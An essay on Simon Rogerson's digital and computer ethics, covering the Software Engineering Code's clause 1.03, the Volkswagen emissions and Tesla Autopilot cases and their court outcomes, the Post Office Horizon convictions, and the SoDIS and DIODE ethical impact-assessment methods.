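# Simon Rogerson on AI, autonomous systems and professional responsibility

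## Who Simon Rogerson is and where AI fits in his digital ethics

Simon Rogerson is Professor Emeritus in Computer Ethics at De Montfort University in Leicester, England. Computer ethics is the study of what people who build, sell and use computers owe to the people those computers affect. It developed as an academic field in the 1980s, and Rogerson became Europe's first professor of it in 1998. Since the mid-1990s he has argued that the makers of a computer system are responsible for its effects on the public. He has applied that view to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in short pieces.

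### From software failure to ethics

Rogerson worked in industry before he turned to ethics. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Rogerson, 2022), he took a degree in computational science at Dundee and joined Thorn Lighting in 1972 as a Fortran programmer. He rose to senior systems analyst, and from 1981 to 1983 managed computer services at Thorn EMI. Leicester Polytechnic, which later became De Montfort University, then hired him under a government scheme to bring computing people into teaching. He taught project management and systems analysis, and came to think that current professional practice was doing little to stop computer projects from failing. That worry led him to ethics, a turn he dates to 1994.

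Rogerson has continued to write and speak about failure. In February 1999, at a British Computer Society debate in Dundee, he proposed the motion that the industry was acting irresponsibly over Y2K, the fault that threatened to make older programs misread dates from January 2000. He also co-wrote conference papers on the collapse of Barings Bank and wrote one of his magazine columns about the Chinook helicopter disaster.

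In 1995 he founded the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort and launched it at the first ETHICOMP, a conference series on the ethics of computing that he conceived and co-directed until 2013. He helped to write the Software Engineering Code, the professional code of two large American computing societies, and drafted ethics guidelines for the European Union's research programme of 2007 to 2013. Those guidelines required every computing project the programme funded to address its ethical issues explicitly. His record suggests that he wants procedures a working project manager can follow, and he does not offer a theory of machine minds.

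Between 2021 and 2023 he gathered the work into three books, the Ethical Digital Technology trilogy. *The Evolving Landscape of Ethical Digital Technology* is an anthology of pieces from twenty-five years. *Ethical Digital Technology in Practice* draws on his trade-magazine articles and blogs, and *Imagine! Ethical Digital Technology for Everyone* is a book of stories, pictures and poems for the general public. The key message, Rogerson (2023) writes in *Technology Ethics*, is that digital ethics should "underpin and indeed drive" how people build and use the technology. He wrote that summary in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and did not mention AI in it.

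### The definition and its two wordings

"Digital ethics" is Rogerson's current name for what he called information ethics in 1997. Introducing a set of conference papers in a business ethics journal that year, he wrote that the goal of information ethics is to integrate information technology and human values so that the technology "advances and protects human values rather than doing damage to them" (quoted on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work). *Reimagining digital technology for everybody*, his later article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, defines "what we should now call digital ethics" in almost the same way, as integrating technology with human values so that it "advances the values, rather than doing damage to them".

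In the new version, Rogerson uses new names for the field and the technology, and drops the verb "protects". The omission could matter, because protecting privacy against other people's intrusions is a larger task than not intruding oneself. But he gives no sign that he meant anything by it, and the rest of the sentence is nearly word for word the same.

The definition has lasted so well partly because it mentions no particular machine. It covers any digital technology, including AI, so nobody has to rewrite it when a new product arrives. But being so general, it also settles very little. A hospital program that searches patients' records for early signs of cancer advances health and may damage privacy, and the definition doesn't specify how to weigh these values or who should weigh them.

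### What he has written about AI

Simon Rogerson has done little work on AI, and the earliest of it concerned medicine. He wrote two papers with H. King and J. Garibaldi. The first, from 2001, was about which intelligent systems doctors and dentists already used routinely. The second, from 2002, was titled "Intelligent medical systems: partner or tool?". He also supervised King's 2005 doctoral thesis on health workers' attitudes to AI.

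In a second group of papers, Rogerson used AI as a tool for studying ethics. From 1998 he and his research students worked on case-based reasoners, programs that use an AI technique to handle a new problem by retrieving similar old ones. They wanted to help people understand the ethical issues in failed computer projects. A 2005 paper describes such a system for computing students.

In 2013 he and Bernd Stahl, a colleague at the De Montfort centre, published the chapter "Ethical issues of emerging ICT applications — a Euro-landscape" (ICT is information and communication technology). The title matches that of ETICA, a European Union project that ran from 2009 to 2011 with a budget of €900,000, which Rogerson lists among his research activities. It refers to emerging technologies as a class and doesn't mention AI specifically. He discussed driver-assistance software in a 2017 paper on Volkswagen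 and Tesla.

Rogerson responded only briefly to the public excitement over chatbots. In 2023 he listed AI among the big issues of the digital world, and De Montfort University's *DMU expert on the five big issues facing digital technology* quotes him describing it as the latest "technological bandwagon". His magazine article *Practical digital ethics*, published the same year, urged wider awareness of digital ethics in general. His online lecture *Ethical Digital Technology* (Rogerson, 2024) had a twenty-minute slot for the talk itself.

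Rogerson's most recent piece on AI dates from January 2025. He wrote it for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, and Stuff reprinted it as *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In it he turns to five dead writers for guidance: Ada Lovelace, Alan Turing, George Orwell, Norbert Wiener and Stephen Hawking.

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote notes on Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She foresaw that such a machine might compose music but held that people would have to originate whatever it produced. Rogerson agrees with her about current models, which he says are "still not really thinking" and assemble sentences from probabilities. He offers no argument for this, though his essay begins with OpenAI's o3 model breaking records.

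Rogerson quotes Turing's 1951 question about what would become of us if machines thought more intelligently than we do. He also cites Turing's proposal to simulate a child's mind, which Turing thought could be "easily programmed", and takes the phrase to imply that we had little to fear. That does not follow, because Turing was talking about how hard the programming would be, and something easy to build can still be dangerous.

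As an experiment, Rogerson takes passages about machines from Orwell's *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937) and replaces the references to machines with "AI". This provides little evidence about AI, since "television" would fit some of the same sentences. But it does show that Rogerson sees AI as the newest technology to play the role that machines in general played for Orwell.

Rogerson takes a warning against the "selfish exploitation" of untested technology from Wiener, an American mathematician whom many regard as the founder of computer ethics. He blames such exploitation for catastrophic IT failures over the years and concludes that the same could now happen with a much more powerful technology. He also quotes Hawking, who went further and feared that AI might replace humans altogether. But Rogerson closes with a worry he has had since the 1990s, that people will rush a system into use before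 they understand it. The essay in Stuff doesn't propose a way to prevent this, and PhilPeople lists no later work of his on AI.

Rogerson has not written a book on AI, or anything sustained on chatbots or other generative systems. Much of what could be called his position on AI is inferred from his writing about digital technology in general.

### Does AI need an ethics of its own?

The inference is fair only if AI is the same kind of thing as the technology Rogerson was writing about, and he evidently thinks it is. *Ethical Digital Technology*, FS Club's announcement of his 2024 lecture, describes the adoption of AI as "the latest evolutionary step" in a story where disasters "have occurred, are occurring and will occur" and the response often comes too late. Since the step is the adoption of AI, the phrase describes an evolution in the conduct of organisations that take up technology.

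Rogerson has not set out a formal argument from this premise, but one is easy to reconstruct. People make digital technology, as Rogerson insists in the BCS article, and people decide where to use it. Since AI is digital technology, the duties that computer ethics has worked out for makers and users should also apply to AI, and there is no need to work out a new set.

The best test of this comes from Stahl, Rogerson's co-author in 2013. *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI towards an ethics of digital ecosystems* (Stahl, 2021) compares the literatures on computer ethics and the ethics of AI to find out how far they differ. For computer ethics, Stahl started from an article by James Moor that asked what the field was, Deborah Johnson's 1985 textbook and Terrell Bynum's surveys, then added edited volumes and conference papers, including those of ETHICOMP. For AI, he used Müller's overview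 in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, reviews of ethical principles, recent monographs, new journals, policy documents and media coverage. He compared the technology the two literatures cover, the issues, the theories, the proposed remedies, and the importance that the public attaches to them.

This is one scholar's reading of texts he selected but did not count or code. He concedes that the boundary between the two literatures is fuzzy. He also belonged to the centre that Rogerson founded, so he knew computer ethics from the inside and might be expected to overestimate its influence.

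Stahl found "a high level of consistency" in the issues discussed. Both literatures cover privacy, data protection, security and the wider effects of technology on society. In 1985 the editor of a special issue on computer ethics named its central problem as the replacement of people by computers, particularly in tasks that require judgement, and an article on AI could still open with that problem today. The ownership of programs and data once took up much of computer ethics but has faded as a topic, and subscription services have since settled part of the dispute in practice.

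The issues that AI adds to the list come largely from machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data. Such systems need very large datasets, and it is difficult to trace how they get from input to output. Stahl attributes to this combination the worries about transparency, accountability, bias and discrimination that are common in the newer literature. He adds the debate over trustworthy AI, where he objects that policymakers use ethics to make people accept the technology. He also adds long-term questions about machines with general or superhuman intelligence, which in 2021 he could still describe as not prominent in policy discussions. His comparison predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the continuity holds for later systems.

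He concludes that the ethics of AI is "to a significant degree" a continuation and extension of computer ethics. He thinks both names will become outdated. "Computer ethics" lost its usefulness as a term once phones, cars and washing machines all contained computers, and he expects the same to happen to "AI". He would rather study how ethical issues arise where technology, organisations and society meet, whatever the technology. Rogerson's "digital ethics" is already fairly close to that, because it emphasises people and isn't tied to a particular machine.

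Still, shared issues do not prove that the old answers will work for AI. According to Stahl, Moor thought computers were special because they are logically malleable, meaning that people put them to uses their designers never foresaw. This is just as true of AI, and it supports Rogerson, because it means that computer ethics has always had to deal with surprise. But Moor was describing surprises that come from users, while Wiener, who compared a learning machine to a genie in a bottle, was concerned with surprises that come from the machine. In the passage that Rogerson quotes in Stuff, Wiener warns that a machine which learns, and decides on the basis of its learning, will "in no way be obliged" to decide as we should have decided. No designer wrote down how such a machine will behave. An engineer can in principle find the faulty line in a payroll program, but a learning system may have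 no such line, which makes a duty to check one's work much harder to define.

Rogerson does not discuss this difference. It does not refute his premise, because people still chose to train and release the system, and he can hold them to account for those choices. The premise seems sound for questions about who suffers harm and who should have considered the people harmed, but it is a much weaker guide to what careful engineering involves when nobody can tell from the code how the system will behave.

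Stahl found that writers on computer ethics and on the ethics of AI both recommend education and methods that help developers. But computer ethics also put great weight on professionalism, the idea that computing people should form a profession with codes and duties, as doctors do. That idea is much less visible in the ethics of AI, where writers rely on lists of principles, a method they share with medical ethics, and on human rights law and new legislation, which computer ethics never attracted on the same scale. Stahl doubts that computing fully became a profession, and he regards AI as "at best" a sub-profession. Anyone who wants to hold AI developers to professional duties, as Rogerson does, therefore has to make a new case for them.

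## What software engineers and their employers owe the public

Rogerson argues that because software affects people, those who plan, design, write or run it owe the public sound work that does some good, even under commercial pressure. Rogerson (2017), in *Is professional practice at risk following the Volkswagen and Tesla revelations?*, describes a "headlong drive for efficiency and effectiveness" that may have brought gains but has also led to "unscrupulous or reckless actions". He argues that organisations often neglect ethics until a harmful event causes an outcry and they have to account for it. He uses Volkswagen and Tesla as examples and judges the role of their software engineers by the Software Engineering Code.

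### The Code and clause 1.03

The Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society, the two societies behind the Code, approved it in late 1998 after about two years of drafts and consultation. Its first principle, as the IEEE Computer Society publishes it, is that engineers "shall act consistently with the public interest". Clause 1.01 makes them fully responsible for their own work. Under clause 1.02 they must moderate their own interests, and those of their employer, client and users, with the public good, which limits how far they may follow an employer's wishes.

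Clause 1.03 matters most for unfinished software. Engineers may approve a program only if they already have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe, meets its specifications, has passed suitable tests and will not harm people's quality of life, their privacy or the environment. Safety and testing are separate requirements, so a program that passes every test can still fail the clause if the tests missed a danger. The clause does not require certainty. Engineers must judge how much evidence makes a belief well founded, and that judgement is hardest to defend when a manager wants to meet a launch date.

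Rogerson applies the Code to anyone responsible for planning, designing, programming or implementing software, whatever their job title. That includes many managers, but it does not obviously include the company itself, since a company is not a member of a profession.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Rogerson went through the Volkswagen case clause by clause in a 2018 article. In 2006 the company began designing a diesel engine for stricter American emission limits. When its engineers could not make the engine comply, they wrote software that recognised when a car was being tested in a laboratory. The car met the limits during the test but emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. These gases help form ozone and fine particles that damage health. The scandal broke in September 2015. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty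 of $2.8 billion over about 590,000 cars sold in the United States.

This software was not AI and did what its designers intended, so responsibility is much easier to assign than it would be for a system that behaved in ways its makers did not expect.

Rogerson finds that eight clauses were broken. One is clause 1.03, because the fumes harm health and the environment. For the same reason, he argues that carmakers should class emissions software as safety critical, meaning that its failure can kill or seriously injure people. Clauses 1.06 and 6.07 forbid deception and misleading claims about software. Rogerson argues that the program was designed to deceive, so engineers cannot defend it by saying that it performed as designed. Clauses 3.03 and 6.06 require engineers to deal with the legal and ethical issues in a project and to obey the law. He cannot tell whether the engineers knew they were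 breaking the law, but he holds that ignorance would not excuse them.

The remaining three clauses require engineers to disclose dangers to the appropriate people (1.04), report social concerns to the employer or client (2.07), and go to the authorities about serious breaches of the Code when consulting those involved would be useless or dangerous (6.13). Some people at Volkswagen questioned the software and were told not to get caught. Rogerson found no evidence that any engineer disclosed it, but he was working from the US Justice Department's statement of facts and published commentary, and his account of what individual engineers knew is partly conjecture.

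The engineers may have found it hard to refuse. Rogerson describes an autocratic company with a compliant culture, where people who underperformed could lose their jobs and the firm's own code of conduct conflicted with the professional one. He accepts that whistleblowers suffer personally. He writes that education can give engineers some of the courage they need, but that the result also depends on structural and psychological supports in their workplace. Even so, he holds that an engineer whose superiors are part of the fraud should report it outside the company. The article doesn't specify these supports, and without them he is asking a good deal of an employee.

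### Tesla and public beta testing

Autopilot is Tesla's name for a set of driver-assistance features that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must watch the road at all times. Tesla released the software to customers as a beta, an unfinished version. Rogerson's 2017 paper treats this public testing as a second case, along with Volkswagen, of efficiency pursued "without proper ethical consideration".

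Pairing Tesla with Volkswagen is harsh, because Volkswagen hid what its software did, whereas Tesla told drivers that Autopilot was a beta and that they had to supervise it. Someone could still object to Tesla's beta release under clause 1.03. A company that releases a beta expects its users to find faults. Such faults do little harm in an email program, but in a car they can kill people, including some who may never have agreed to take part in a test. The clause can't reasonably forbid all learning from use, since no carmaker can test a car on every road in advance. But it does require the maker to have good grounds for thinking the car is safe on the roads where customers will drive it.

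Vincent (2018), in *Ethical Implications*, applied the same Code to Autopilot after a crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. A Tesla on Autopilot steered left, sped up to about 71 miles per hour and hit a highway divider without braking, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Vincent finds three breaches of the Code. Tesla published its own account of the crash while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was still investigating, and the board removed the company from the investigation. Vincent counts that as a failure to cooperate on a matter of grave public concern (clause 1.05). He also finds inadequate testing (clause 3.10) and misleading marketing (clause 6.07).

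His discussion of testing is the most useful part. He grants that nobody can test a car in every situation and recommends phased deployment, in which the software works only in the conditions where its makers have tested it. He is less convincing when he argues that Tesla's cameras and radar must be insufficient because nearly all its rivals use lidar, a laser sensor. Their choice does not prove that lidar is necessary. He also treats the company as a software engineer, although the professional code he applies was written for people.

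Vincent reports Tesla's defence that keeping Autopilot from the public would lead to more deaths, and that nobody hears about the accidents it prevents. He also gives figures of one death per 320 million miles for Tesla's cars and one per 86 million for other vehicles. If Autopilot caused that difference, the Code's concern for the public good would count in favour of releasing it. But Tesla's cars are fairly new and expensive compared with the other vehicles on the road, so the figures do not isolate the software's effect. Even if Autopilot did reduce deaths on average, that would not excuse leaving out a safeguard that could have made it safer.

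### What courts and regulators decided about Autopilot

A crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 led to the fullest public examination of these questions. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. George McGee was driving a Model S on a rural road with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, which took the car from Autopilot's 45-mile-per-hour limit to 62, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not sound an alert or brake. It struck the Tahoe, which hit and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

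McGee admitted that watching the road was his job, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Tesla also let drivers use Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature, on roads like this one, although according to its manual the feature was for highways and limited-access roads. McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, and he would often pull over, put the car in park, and then carry on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict him. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later concluded that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive. According to the court's order, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also admitted that customers supplied the data Tesla used to improve Autopilot, which is close to the practice Rogerson objected to in 2017.

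In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The award against the company was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in a case where the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the 2025 case differed because the victim, Benavides Leon, was a third party. She had not bought the car or accepted its warnings, so consent Tesla obtained from its drivers could not cover her.

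Tesla appealed, and business groups supported it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs said that the Model S should have had geofencing (a block on using Autopilot outside suitable areas), a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups reply that none of these was customary in 2019 and that punishing a firm for leaving them out will discourage new safety inventions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

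Their argument is strongest on braking, because a car that brakes for imaginary hazards may cause a collision behind it. It is weaker on geofencing, because Tesla had told drivers in the manual where not to use Autosteer. In any case, industry custom is not the standard in clause 1.03. If every carmaker released software too early, none would have better grounds for thinking it safe. But the plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, which leaves some doubt about how much the missing block mattered.

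The California DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had found the marketing terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading and unlawful. Vincent had reached much the same view under clause 6.07 seven years earlier. After the DMV's finding, Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

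Other cases have had mixed outcomes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reports that Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 death. Ehsan (2026), in *Tesla Just Won in Court*, reports a federal appeals ruling that buyers of Tesla's self-driving system cannot sue as a class. Neither the settlement nor the ruling determined whether the software was fit for release. Autopilot is also not the cause of every crash that involves it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver in a fatal Texas crash had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system.

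### The Horizon convictions

Tesla blamed a careless driver in the Key Largo case, but the British Post Office blamed people who had done nothing wrong. Its Horizon accounting system, installed in 1999, had faults that produced false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts convicted sub-postmasters who ran the branches. In *Practical digital ethics* Rogerson calls them "human scapegoats" for a failure that others covered up, and says the only evidence against them was unverified digital forensics. Horizon was not AI either, but it shows how much harm an institution can do when it trusts a computer's output over the people who use it.

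Rogerson writes that "many" of 736 convictions were overturned in 2020, but that date is wrong for nearly all of them. Southwark Crown Court quashed the first six in December 2020, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39 more in April 2021. Most convictions still stood when his article appeared in 2023, and Parliament quashed the bulk of them through an Act in May 2024. The error does not affect his ethical point, but it makes the legal system seem to have corrected its mistakes much faster than it did.

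He also notes that lawyers had been involved since the start of the project and drafted contracts for testing the system. He cites the law professor Richard Moorhead's view that incentives in some contracts may have encouraged engineers at Fujitsu, the supplier, to act unethically. If so, some of the pressure on those engineers came from people the Software Engineering Code hardly applies to.

### Codes without teeth

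Volkswagen's engineers had a code of ethics available to them, but it did not stop the fraud. In *A code of ethics in IT*, published in October 2015, Robert Merkel, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, argued that this should be expected. He was discussing the Australian Computer Society's code, which also puts the public interest first. He points out that businesses pay for most computing work and expect it to serve their interests. Lawyers and accountants face the same pressure, but bodies backed by law control who may practise in their professions. Computing has no such gatekeeper, and employers seldom ask for one, so a company that wants unethical work done will find someone somewhere in the world to do it.

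Oliver Burmeister, who had chaired the revision of the Australian code, replied that a young profession cannot compel people to join and has to persuade them. He saw signs of a shift in values. A survey on professional ethics drew 351 responses from the society's members in 2006 and 2,315 in 2013. The increase may reflect growing interest or just a better-run survey, and it is little evidence that anyone has refused an order.

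Rogerson himself conceded much of this in a 2017 editorial. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he wrote that codes provide the detail for sound practice, but that to suggest they alone can resolve unethical practice "is folly". Anyone can now build a system that millions of people may use, he argued, and its effects spread quickly and are hard to reverse, so he wants an approach that involves all members of society. Merkel worried that professionals would ignore their code, but Rogerson's reason also covers builders who have no profession at all.

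Professional registration is meant to supply the missing force. After the Volkswagen scandal, BCS called for a strong code of conduct for people in technology roles. In a later paper, citing Horizon, it went further and recommended that everyone in a high-stakes computing role, particularly in AI, be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence and ethics. It also recommended that chief executives and boards without technical training share accountability, and that whistleblowers be protected. Bernd Stahl, who had doubted that computing ever fully became a profession, co-wrote the paper.

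The paper draws on a 2023 survey of 1,304 BCS members. About 19% had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year. The paper's figure of "about a third" also includes the 12% who weren't sure. Asked how their organisation had supported them in raising an issue, 41% of those who replied said it had given no support. Of that group, 13% had been threatened with dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their roles. The respondents were volunteers from a professional body's membership, so the percentages may not hold for the wider workforce. But they suggest that the isolation Rogerson saw at Volkswagen also occurs at other companies.

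If engineers had to be registered, they could lose their licences, and employers might have to respect that risk as a reason to refuse work. Horizon is an awkward example for supporters of registration, because lawyers helped to bring the prosecutions even though they already belong to a licensed profession that can discipline its members. Registration also can't cover the amateur builders in Rogerson's editorial. It is easier to justify as support for employees under pressure than as a general remedy.

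### Learning systems and many hands

Another objection is that, even if codes could have force, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame for some harms. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could foresee or control, and a learning system may do things that its makers neither intended nor could have predicted. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap.

Rogerson does not answer the objection directly in his work on Volkswagen, Tesla or Horizon, but his premises suggest a reply. People decide whether to release a system, however it behaves afterwards, and Clause 1.03 applies when they approve it. If the makers cannot say how the system will behave in a situation it is likely to encounter, they have no well-founded belief that it is safe there and should not approve it for that use. On this view, a company that releases the system anyway cannot use its unpredictability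 as an excuse.

This reply works well for most of the Autopilot dispute. Letting Autosteer run on county roads and selling it under the name "Autopilot" were product decisions, not behaviour a machine had learned. The Florida verdict therefore does little to test the responsibility gap in its difficult form.

The hard case is a system that its makers tested carefully and limited to suitable conditions, but that still does harm in a way nobody could have expected. If the clause forbade releasing any system that might do this, it would forbid nearly all machine learning. If it allows release on good statistical evidence, someone may still die even though the makers complied. Strict product liability sometimes lets a court make the company pay without finding anyone careless. That compensates the victim's family, but neither the payment nor Rogerson's premises show that any engineer did wrong.

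Responsibility is also harder to assign when many people are involved. One team writes the lane-keeping program, another decides where drivers may use it, and somebody else chooses its name. Each may do an acceptable job while the product as a whole misleads people. Clause 1.01 makes engineers responsible for their own work, so they cannot shift the blame for it to the group, but a danger that arises from the combination may not be in any one person's work. Whoever approves the release is the most likely person to answer for such a danger, provided the company has given that person the information and the authority to refuse.

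## Building ethics in before release

Clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code applies when an engineer approves a program. By then the company has spent its money and promised a date, so a serious objection is expensive to act on. Rogerson wants people to raise ethical questions much earlier, while planning the system. He writes in *Practical digital ethics* that developers must address these questions "during the digital technology process" and embed them "within the digital technology product". The process is how people work, including whom they consult and what a junior engineer may refuse to do, and the product is what they deliver. He asks for both because a conscientious team can still build something harmful if nobody thought about who would use it.

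Rogerson argues for considering ethics early partly because law is slow. In 2022 he wrote, in Computer Weekly's *Reimagining ethical digital technology*, that Britain's Online Safety Bill came too late for people who had already suffered online, some of whom had died. He calls law made only after a technology has done harm reactive legislation. He wants developers to study social impact as they build, so that early warnings can prompt legislation in time.

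Early law has its own problem, because legislators have to guess how the technology will develop. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add one before the Act passed in 2024. A team that assesses its own system has to guess less, since it at least knows what it is trying to build.

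### Compliance culture and practical wisdom

Rogerson doesn't expect more rules to solve the problem. He argues in Computer Weekly that rules may offer some guidance but easily become instruments of "blatant superficial compliance". He uses the term compliance culture to describe organisations that satisfy the rules superficially without discussing the ethical questions. He says it has taken a firm hold in industry and government, though the article offers no evidence of how common it is. Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests only partly fits the term, because the company also broke the law. A better example would be a firm that publishes a long privacy notice, knows that nobody reads it, and collects everything the notice permits.

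He proposes phronesis and praxis instead. Phronesis is "practical wisdom where values intersect with knowledge". Aristotle used the term for the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for. Praxis is practical, thoughtful action. Suppose a hospital's consent form meets every legal requirement, but frightened patients sign it unread. A manager with phronesis would notice this, and praxis would mean changing the form or when staff present it.

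This proposal's weakness is that it is harder for an outsider to check whether a company's managers were wise than whether they followed a rule. Rules also protect employees, because an engineer who refuses an order can defend herself more easily by citing a clause than by citing her own good judgement. Rogerson can accept both points because he keeps the rules, but he still needs a way to make the discussion happen.

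The article suggests that an organisation needs a presence in eleven "spheres": its sector, research and development, delivery of products and services, physical premises, the virtual world, politics, partnerships, the profession, corporate leadership, finance, and international work. Rogerson calls involvement across all of them, with ethical and social perspectives taken into account, a "blueprint", but it is really a list of areas. A hospital deciding whether to release a diagnostic program might use it as a reminder to consult its partners and the professional bodies, but the list doesn't specify what to ask them or what answer should stop the release. The nearest thing to a test is the requirement that products be useful and grounded in valid research.

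### How SoDIS works

Rogerson had already helped to design something more usable. He and Don Gotterbarn, an American software engineer who led the drafting of the Software Engineering Code, developed the Software Development Impact Statement, or SoDIS, in the late 1990s. Gotterbarn, in *An Ethical Decision Support Tool*, compares it to an environmental impact statement, where much of the value lies in what people discover while writing it. Conventional risk management asks what could make a project late, over budget or short of its specification. SoDIS asks whom the project could hurt, and it has four steps:

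1. The team lists the stakeholders, both those directly involved in the project and those further away whom it may affect.
2. The team lists the tasks in the project plan.
3. For every task, the team goes through the stakeholders one at a time and asks whether completing the task could wrong that person or group. A questionnaire built on five ethical principles guides the answers, and the developer has to consider the stakeholder's rights as well as the developer's own obligations.
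4. The team records the details of each significant problem with a possible solution, then changes the task or adds a new one.

The last step matters most to a manager because it turns an ethical concern into a task in the plan that somebody has to carry out.

In 2023 Rogerson mentioned a planned NHS service that would let patients run their own health checks online, and said it was unclear what would happen to a "digital outcast", someone whom digital services leave behind. The example below, which is not Rogerson's own, applies the method to a hypothetical version of the service that uses AI to decide who needs an appointment. It uses three requirements, each standing for the tasks needed to implement it.

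| Requirement | Patient with a smartphone | Person without internet access | Family doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect symptoms through an app | May leave out a symptom the app never asks about | Cannot use the service | Loses what an examination would have revealed |
| Use an AI model to sort cases by urgency | May have a heart attack that the model rates as indigestion | May wait behind app users for an appointment | Has to act on a ranking nobody can explain |
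| Keep the answers to retrain the model | May not expect this use of health records | Is missing from the data, so the model may suit such people badly | May find that the rankings have changed without warning |

The team would then change the plan. It could add a telephone service that feeds into the same queue, and test the model on past cases with known diagnoses, reporting results for older patients separately. It could also ask patients' permission before reusing their answers, and require a doctor to approve each retrained version.

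Some of the entries conflict. If the team sets the model to rate more cases as urgent, it will miss fewer heart attacks, but doctors will see more people who don't need them and other patients will wait longer. SoDIS requires the team to write down both effects. The four steps include no rule for how many longer waits are worth one heart attack caught in time, so the team has to decide that itself.

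No single team can make all of the changes, because the software supplier can test the model but only the health service can keep a telephone line open. In *Extending the SoDIS Process*, Szejko and Ryba deal with this by analysing the customer's side and the supplier's side separately, each with its own stakeholders, risks and new tasks. They divide a project into planning, negotiation, development and deployment. They also built a prototype program to support the analysis, but it did not link the resulting tasks to dates, so a manager would still have to schedule them.

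One practical worry is the number of questions the method could require. A project with 40 tasks and 10 stakeholders has 400 task-stakeholder pairs, and one question per pair for each of the five principles would make 2,000. People answering that many questions will be tempted to write "no problem" without much thought, so a procedure meant to make them think could produce the superficial compliance that Rogerson complains of.

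### The evidence that SoDIS helps

Gotterbarn first tried the approach in his own classes in the United States and reported positive results. He then developed a prototype tool with a grant from the National Science Foundation, and a research programme followed in 2001. In *SoDIS SEPIA*, Clear, McHaney and Gotterbarn describe the programme's growing network of educational and commercial partners in New Zealand, Australia and the United States, and acknowledge how hard it was to start from nothing. Teaching remained a large part of the work. In *Using SoDIS as a Risk Analysis Process*, Gotterbarn and Clear (2004) use brief case studies to show how students might learn the method and its software, the SoDIS Project Auditor.

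The boldest claim is in *Responsible Risk Assessment with Software Development* (Gotterbarn and Rogerson, 2005), which reports that developers applied SoDIS to projects in different domains on several continents, and calls its successes "strong evidence" that narrow project objectives are a root cause of IT failures. The successes are weak support for that conclusion, because a team willing to spend weeks on an impact statement is probably careful in other ways, and its project might have gone well anyway. To show that SoDIS made the difference, someone, preferably not a designer of the method, would have to compare these projects with similar ones that didn't use it.

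SoDIS plausibly helps people find problems. Anyone who has to consider people without internet access for each of three requirements is less likely to overlook that group. The company may still choose not to spend money on meeting the group's needs.

### DIODE and the wider assessment

SoDIS starts from a project plan, so it is of little use to a government department with questions about a technology that nobody has yet turned into a product. DIODE also covers that earlier stage. Harris, Duquenoy and colleagues, including Rogerson, designed it for BCS in *Ethical Assessment of New Technologies* (2010; journal publication 2011). People in business and government kept asking the BCS ethics panel about new technologies. The panel thought these people should answer such questions themselves, but found that most of them, and its own members, were "ill-equipped and untrained" for the task.

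DIODE is named after its five stages: definitions, issues, options, decisions and explanations. Assessors first define the technology and the ethical questions it raises. They then identify who may be affected, consult them where appropriate, and examine risks and rewards in terms of both consequences and duties. At the options stage they can consider more than a yes or a no, and often the answer is to go ahead with safeguards and checkpoints. At the decision stage they look again at minority interests, give their reasons and state what would make them reopen the decision. Finally, they explain the decision to others, in public where possible.

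DIODE has two channels. A strategic assessment covers a technology in general, such as biometrics or robotics, and may lead to policy, standards or legislation. A project assessment covers one application and may change its specification or business plan. Before starting a project assessment, users check whether anyone has recently done a strategic assessment of the technology. They can go ahead without one, which is sensible for a familiar technology but also lets a company in a hurry skip the broader questions.

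Harris and colleagues call DIODE a "meta-methodology", meaning that it organises an assessment and lets users choose the tools for each part. SoDIS is one of the tools Harris and colleagues suggest. For the health-check service, a strategic DIODE assessment might address whether AI should decide who sees a doctor at all. SoDIS would later be used to examine the tasks needed to build the service the health authority had chosen.

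The designers wanted assessors to consider a wide enough range of concerns, so they took individual rights, education, non-discrimination, the environment and justice from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They admit that this foundation is incomplete, because human rights documents deal mostly with justice from the state, while disputes over technology often arise between companies and their customers.

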